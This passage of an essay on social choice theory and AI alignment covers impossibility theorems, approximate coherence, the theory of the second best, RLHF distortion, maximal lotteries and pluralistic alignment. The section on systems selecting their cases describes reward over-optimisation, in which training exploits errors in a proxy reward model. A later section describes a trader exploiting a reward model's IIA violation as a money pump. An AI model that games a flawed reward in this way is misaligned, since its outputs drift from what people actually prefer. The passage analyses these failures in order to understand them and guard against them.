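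An impossibility theorem may also leave most decisions unaffected. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) calls a profile an *impasse* if no decision on it satisfies a given axiom. The paper proves that when an axiom concerns only profiles and outcomes, some rule always satisfies it if and only if there are no impasses. For example, a requirement to elect the Condorcet winner leads to an impasse whenever there is no Condorcet winner, but that happened in only 1.3% of the Scottish council elections. A rule could meet the requirement in all the others.

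### Degrees of coherence

Philosophers have studied a similar question about degrees of belief, or credences. A person's credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Nobody's credences are fully coherent, so Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, asks why it is better to be nearly coherent than wildly incoherent. The answer depends on whether coherence is valuable only when it is complete or also when it is partial. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, explains Staffel's distinction with two examples. A dream job is a winner-take-all good, because the second-best candidate gets nothing. Learning a language is different, since each improvement is useful even if you never become fluent. Staffel argues that coherence is like learning a language.

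One argument uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses someone with 20% credence that a coin will land heads and 20% that it will land tails. This person would sell two bets for 20 cents each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. One of the bets must pay, so the person loses 60 cents, or 30 cents per dollar staked. Raising both credences to 35% halves the sure loss. It also makes the credences more accurate however the coin lands, reducing their total squared error from 0.68 to 0.545.

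These benefits depend on how we measure closeness. De Bona and Staffel, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), show that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, provided the measures of incoherence and inaccuracy are suitably matched. With squared error, moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences is one such way. Other routes lack this guarantee. For example, raising only the credence in tails from 20% to 50% also halves the sure loss, but the squared error rises to 0.89 if the coin lands heads. Staffel also notes that different distance measures can rank the same credences differently.

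Even the guaranteed route can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the person in Konek's example knows that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, and must choose between two options:

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If the person relies on the 20% credence in heads, they correctly choose G. But moving both credences towards 50% takes the credence in heads past 1/3, and the person then chooses F. This change reduces the expected payoff as well as the sure loss from a Dutch book. Konek concludes that we should measure how well credences guide action, averaged over the decisions a person might face, instead of how much a bookmaker could win. With that measure, some route towards coherence improves both accuracy and decisions, as long as accuracy and decision quality are measured in similar enough ways.

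Likewise, a count of axiom violations is a good guide to an objective's practical value only if the violations it counts are the ones that lead to bad decisions. A low count also may not last. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, by Babic (2021), points out that learning by the usual Bayesian rule can make a nearly coherent person much less coherent. Suppose someone has 3% credence that a rare event will happen, but only 1% that it will happen with rain and 1% that it will happen without rain. The last two figures should add up to the first, but they fall one percentage point short. If the event happens, the rule divides each of them by 3%, giving credences of about 33% in rain and 33% in no rain, which add up to about 67% instead of 100%.

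A deeper difference is that credences can be fully coherent, but the axioms in an impossibility theorem can't all be satisfied together. Jackson describes two strategies for handling several norms at once. The *bundle* strategy measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy them all, while the *piecemeal* strategy measures the distance from each norm separately and combines the results. Staffel thinks the bundle strategy has significant advantages, but it can't be applied to Arrhenius's conditions because no population axiology satisfies them all. Bykvist therefore had to use a piecemeal measure, under which moving closer to one axiom can mean moving away from another.

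### The theory of the second best

Economists know this problem from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An economy has to meet several conditions to be efficient. If it can't meet one, meeting all the others is generally not the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

Suppose a product sells for $10 minus $1 for each unit on the market. Each unit costs $2 to make and does $4 of damage through pollution. Efficiency requires that firms compete and that they pay for the damage. Now compare a monopoly with a competitive market when nobody can make the firms pay:

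| Market | Units sold | Value to buyers | Production cost | Pollution damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4 | $32 | $8 | $16 | $8 |
| Competition | 8 | $48 | $16 | $32 | $0 |

Competition meets one more condition than monopoly does, yet the entire benefit disappears, because the monopolist incidentally limited pollution when it restricted output for profit.

Something similar can happen with voting rules. The earlier rule, which reverses a default comparison only when all 100 voters disagree with it, comes much closer than majority rule to meeting all of Arrow's conditions, because it produces cycles far less often and does equally well on the others. But it keeps the default even when 99 of the 100 voters disagree with it, which is a far worse fault than an occasional cycle.

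Lipsey and Lancaster's theory implies that meeting more conditions can be harmful, not that it usually is. It doesn't apply when a system could meet all the conditions. For example, developers can often fix a reward model that reverses a unanimous preference without giving up unanimity anywhere else. When axioms do conflict, the theory gives a reason not to choose between objectives by counting the axioms each one satisfies.

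### When the system selects its cases

An optimising system searches for options that score well instead of taking cases as they arise. If 0.1% of options involve a violation, a search through 1,000 independently drawn options finds at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A system that finds such an option may not choose it. If violations are unrelated to scores, the top-scoring option involves a violation only 0.1% of the time, however many options the system considers. But violations of unanimity are often related to scores. When the objective ranks one option above another that everyone prefers, it is probably overrating the first, and a search for high scores tends to find overrated options.

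To see how much this matters, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, and that the objective overrates the violating options by some number of standard deviations. The table shows how often the top-scoring option is one of them:

| Overrated by | Best of 1,000 options | Best of 100,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.6% | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations | 11% | 58% |
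| 3 standard deviations | 33% | 99% |

The tested violation rate is 0.1% in every case. If the violating options instead scored badly, searching would make violations rarer.

A low violation rate in testing gives a weaker guarantee as a system searches more options. When a system picks the best of N options, its chance of picking a violation is at most N times the chance of drawing one at random. If the tested rate is 0.1%, the chance of a violation is at most 1% with ten options. With 1,000 options, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

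Training a language model on a reward has a similar effect. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(s × reward), where s is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A large s therefore magnifies small errors in the reward, but their size still matters. In the earlier example where the fitted reward reversed a unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses, s would have to be in the thousands to double the probability of the worse response relative to the better one. If the reward gap were 0.5, an s of 10 would multiply that relative probability by about 150, yet a count of reversed pairs treats the two errors alike.

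Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed the danger of over-optimisation in a 2023 experiment. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues also describe *preference collapse*, in which strong optimisation concentrates a model's output on a few high-reward responses, which can amplify majority views.

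This evidence is only indirectly relevant to axioms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models that mispredicted a single judge, so there was no disagreement to aggregate. Their result should also apply to violations of unanimity that rank a bad response near the top, because an optimiser treats an overrated response the same way whatever caused the error. Reversals between two poor responses matter much less, since a strong optimiser would rarely produce either. Preference collapse is more directly relevant, but it can occur even if the reward satisfies every axiom we require.

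Testing can also miss a violation because the axiom may concern the rule as well as its outputs. Abramowitz and Mattei compare "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" with "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal". A rule that picks Pareto-dominated outcomes on some profiles can still pick a Pareto-optimal one on the current profile, and that decision satisfies only the second axiom. They show that a model trained only on pairs of profiles and outcomes can't learn to tell such axioms apart, even if its training covers every profile. They also argue that using some more complicated axioms to make decisions leads to decisions that violate those axioms. This paradox doesn't arise for axioms that are simply properties of rules, like those in Arrow's theorem.

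### Exploiting a cycle

An outside party can also choose which cases the system faces. Suppose a system would pay one cent for each of three swaps: a for b, b for c, and c for a. If it starts with a, a trader who offers these swaps in turn leaves it with a again, but three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The loss per round is small, but an automated trader that completed 1,000 rounds a second would collect $108,000 in an hour.

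If a system's choices are close to a consistent ranking, its loss on each swap is limited, but its total loss is limited only if the number of swaps is too. Suppose the options have consistent values, and the system never pays more for a swap than the true gain in value plus some small error ε. Over any series of swaps, the gains add up to the value of the last option minus the value of the first, so after T swaps the system is worse off by at most Tε. If ε is a tenth of a cent, 1,000 swaps cost at most a dollar.

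Several things can limit it:

- *Fees.* If every swap costs more than the system would pay for it, no trading happens. Weak cycles are therefore harmless in markets with ordinary transaction costs, while strong ones are not.
- *A budget or a cap on trades.* The system can then lose at most what it has, or T times ε.
- *Memory.* A system that refuses to take back anything it has given up would swap a for b and b for c, then stop. The trader could still offer a slightly altered version of a, so the system also needs to recognise near-duplicates.

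A reward model with fixed scores can't have cyclic preferences, because no series of moves to higher scores returns to its starting point. But if the system refits its rewards whenever the available responses change, a violation of IIA can still produce a cycle of trades. In the earlier example with near-duplicates, a ranks above b, but adding a paraphrase of c reverses their order. A trader who controls the list could add the paraphrase, charge for a swap from a to b, remove the paraphrase, and charge for the swap back. Keeping the rewards fixed during use would prevent this, as would the weighting method that makes rewards insensitive to clones.

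### Measuring lost welfare

We could also measure how much utility people lose instead of counting violations. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A policy here is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each response. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it might achieve only half of that.

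They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each person's comparisons follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone whose utilities for two responses differ by g picks the one they value more with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), so a higher β means more reliable choices.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons reveal little about how much people care. Suppose β is 5. About 20% of people get utility 1 from response x and 0 from every alternative, while the other 80% get 0 from x and 0.1 from each alternative. The first group picks x over an alternative 99% of the time, but the second group picks the alternative only 62% of the time because they care so little about the difference. Overall, x exactly ties with each alternative, and the alternatives tie with each other, so if each person makes only one comparison, the data don't distinguish x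 from the alternatives. Yet x has an average utility of 0.20, and each alternative has 0.08. With a large number of alternatives, any method will probably pick one of them and lose about 60% of the possible welfare.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) in the worst case:

| β | Reliability when utilities differ by 1 | Distortion is at least | Share of possible welfare |
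|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

More reliable choices make the problem worse. When people sometimes pick the option they like less, how often they do so indicates how strongly they prefer the other. That information is lost as these mistakes become rarer.

Standard training on human feedback has a distortion between roughly β and some multiple of β² if the policy can move freely. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, achieves about β/2, the best possible. Developers usually keep the policy close to the original model, which makes the difference much larger. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not sampled independently. Nash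 learning's distortion is still about β/2, relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the original.

Unlike a violation rate, this guarantee remains valid under optimisation, because it describes the trained policy and holds however far the policy may move. However, the analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the ideal policy. The guarantee is also weak when β is large, and it concerns averages, so a policy could neglect a minority and still do well.

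High distortion can also occur without an axiom violation, and vice versa. In the example with response x, a rule that treats every response as tied violates none of Arrow's axioms but loses most of the welfare. Reversing a unanimous preference between two almost equally good responses, however, violates an axiom while losing almost no welfare.

### Randomising over a cycle

In its simplest form, Nash learning follows a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which assigns probabilities to the alternatives instead of picking a single winner. It chooses the probabilities so that, if we draw one alternative from this lottery and another from any rival lottery, the expected majority margin never favours the rival.

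A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. In the Oakland school board election described earlier, Hutchinson would get the highest probability, 61.8%, because the contest between Resnick and Manigo had the largest margin. Manigo would get 33.1% and Resnick 5.1%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule for language models. In one of its examples, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Standard training follows the Borda count, which gives red 7 points and blue 6, although a majority ranks blue first. The maximal lottery always picks blue. The paper cites a theorem that only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions for lotteries, and reports that in its experiments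 the method handled majorities, cycles and irrelevant alternatives better than standard training.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because the output is no longer a ranking. But randomising doesn't remove the conflict, because a majority still prefers somebody else once the Oakland lottery has picked a winner. That seems acceptable for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, since its answers as a whole reflect the disagreement. It is harder to accept for a single irreversible decision. A 51% majority with a common favourite also gets everything it wants. Exact clones don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can, however close they are.

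### Using strengths of preference

A system that knew everyone's utilities could maximise the average. This rule satisfies transitivity and unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two options using only people's utilities for those two. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses information that rankings leave out.

The drawback is that somebody has to compare different people's welfare. Suppose one person gets 1 from x and 0 from y, and another gets 0 from x and 0.6 from y. The average favours x, but doubling the second person's scale makes it favour y. We can't tell which scale is right from either person's own choices. People who know how the system works also have a reason to exaggerate.

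Pairwise comparisons can't supply the missing information, even for two responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in utility, two populations can make identical choices while differing in which response has the higher average utility. Under certain assumptions, though, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about the range of preferences to optimise other goals too, such as favouring a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

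### One objective or several?

Some researchers think all these methods are mistaken to look for one objective that represents everybody. *Mission Impossible*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that when groups hold consistent but conflicting moral judgements about the same actions, no policy can satisfy all of them unless it is degenerate. With stronger disagreement, aggregation can produce a policy misaligned with every group. The paper recommends making disagreement visible instead of averaging it away, and adopting explicit procedures for dealing with it.

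The first claim is a reason to give up on satisfying everyone completely, which an approximate approach doesn't try to do. The second claim is less damaging than it sounds. If one group wants a speed limit of 30 and another wants 50, a limit of 40 is misaligned with both, yet each may prefer it to the other's proposal. A compromise is objectionable when it is worse for everybody than some alternative, and the unanimity condition already rules that out.

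A different objection concerns authority. Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that designing AI around one moral doctrine would impose it on people who don't accept it. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregating people's preferences instead only moves the moral choices elsewhere, because someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule combines them. One of their examples is a moderation system that must keep or remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Polling the platform's users would still involve a decision about how to weigh those facts, but that decision would be hidden in the design of the poll.

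Defenders of a single target can accept this. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat alignment as two tasks, choosing a rule for its properties and then training a model to follow it. This makes the choice of rule explicit and open to criticism, whereas standard training uses the Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

The main alternative is to have several objectives. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes recent work on *pluralistic alignment* as letting different stakeholders set their own targets. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that a system serving a divided society may need several fairness measures, even if they conflict. Developers could train a set of reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreements, then show users several answers or let them choose whose values to follow. Halpern and colleagues note that tailoring answers to each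 user could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) replies that the system must still choose one policy when it acts, an objection that also applies to Eckersley's uncertain objectives. Weighting the objectives brings back a single scale, and asking a person every time is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions.

The strength of this reply depends on whether people have to share the outcome. Two users can get different essays on the same topic, so nobody needs to combine their tastes. But a platform either removes a post for everyone or leaves it up. Separate objectives also don't resolve conflicts within one person's values. Eckersley traces the population theorems to competing aims, such as raising total welfare, raising average welfare and avoiding suffering, and expects similar theorems for freedom, knowledge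 and fairness. Someone who cares about all of these would face the same theorems even if an AI system served only them.
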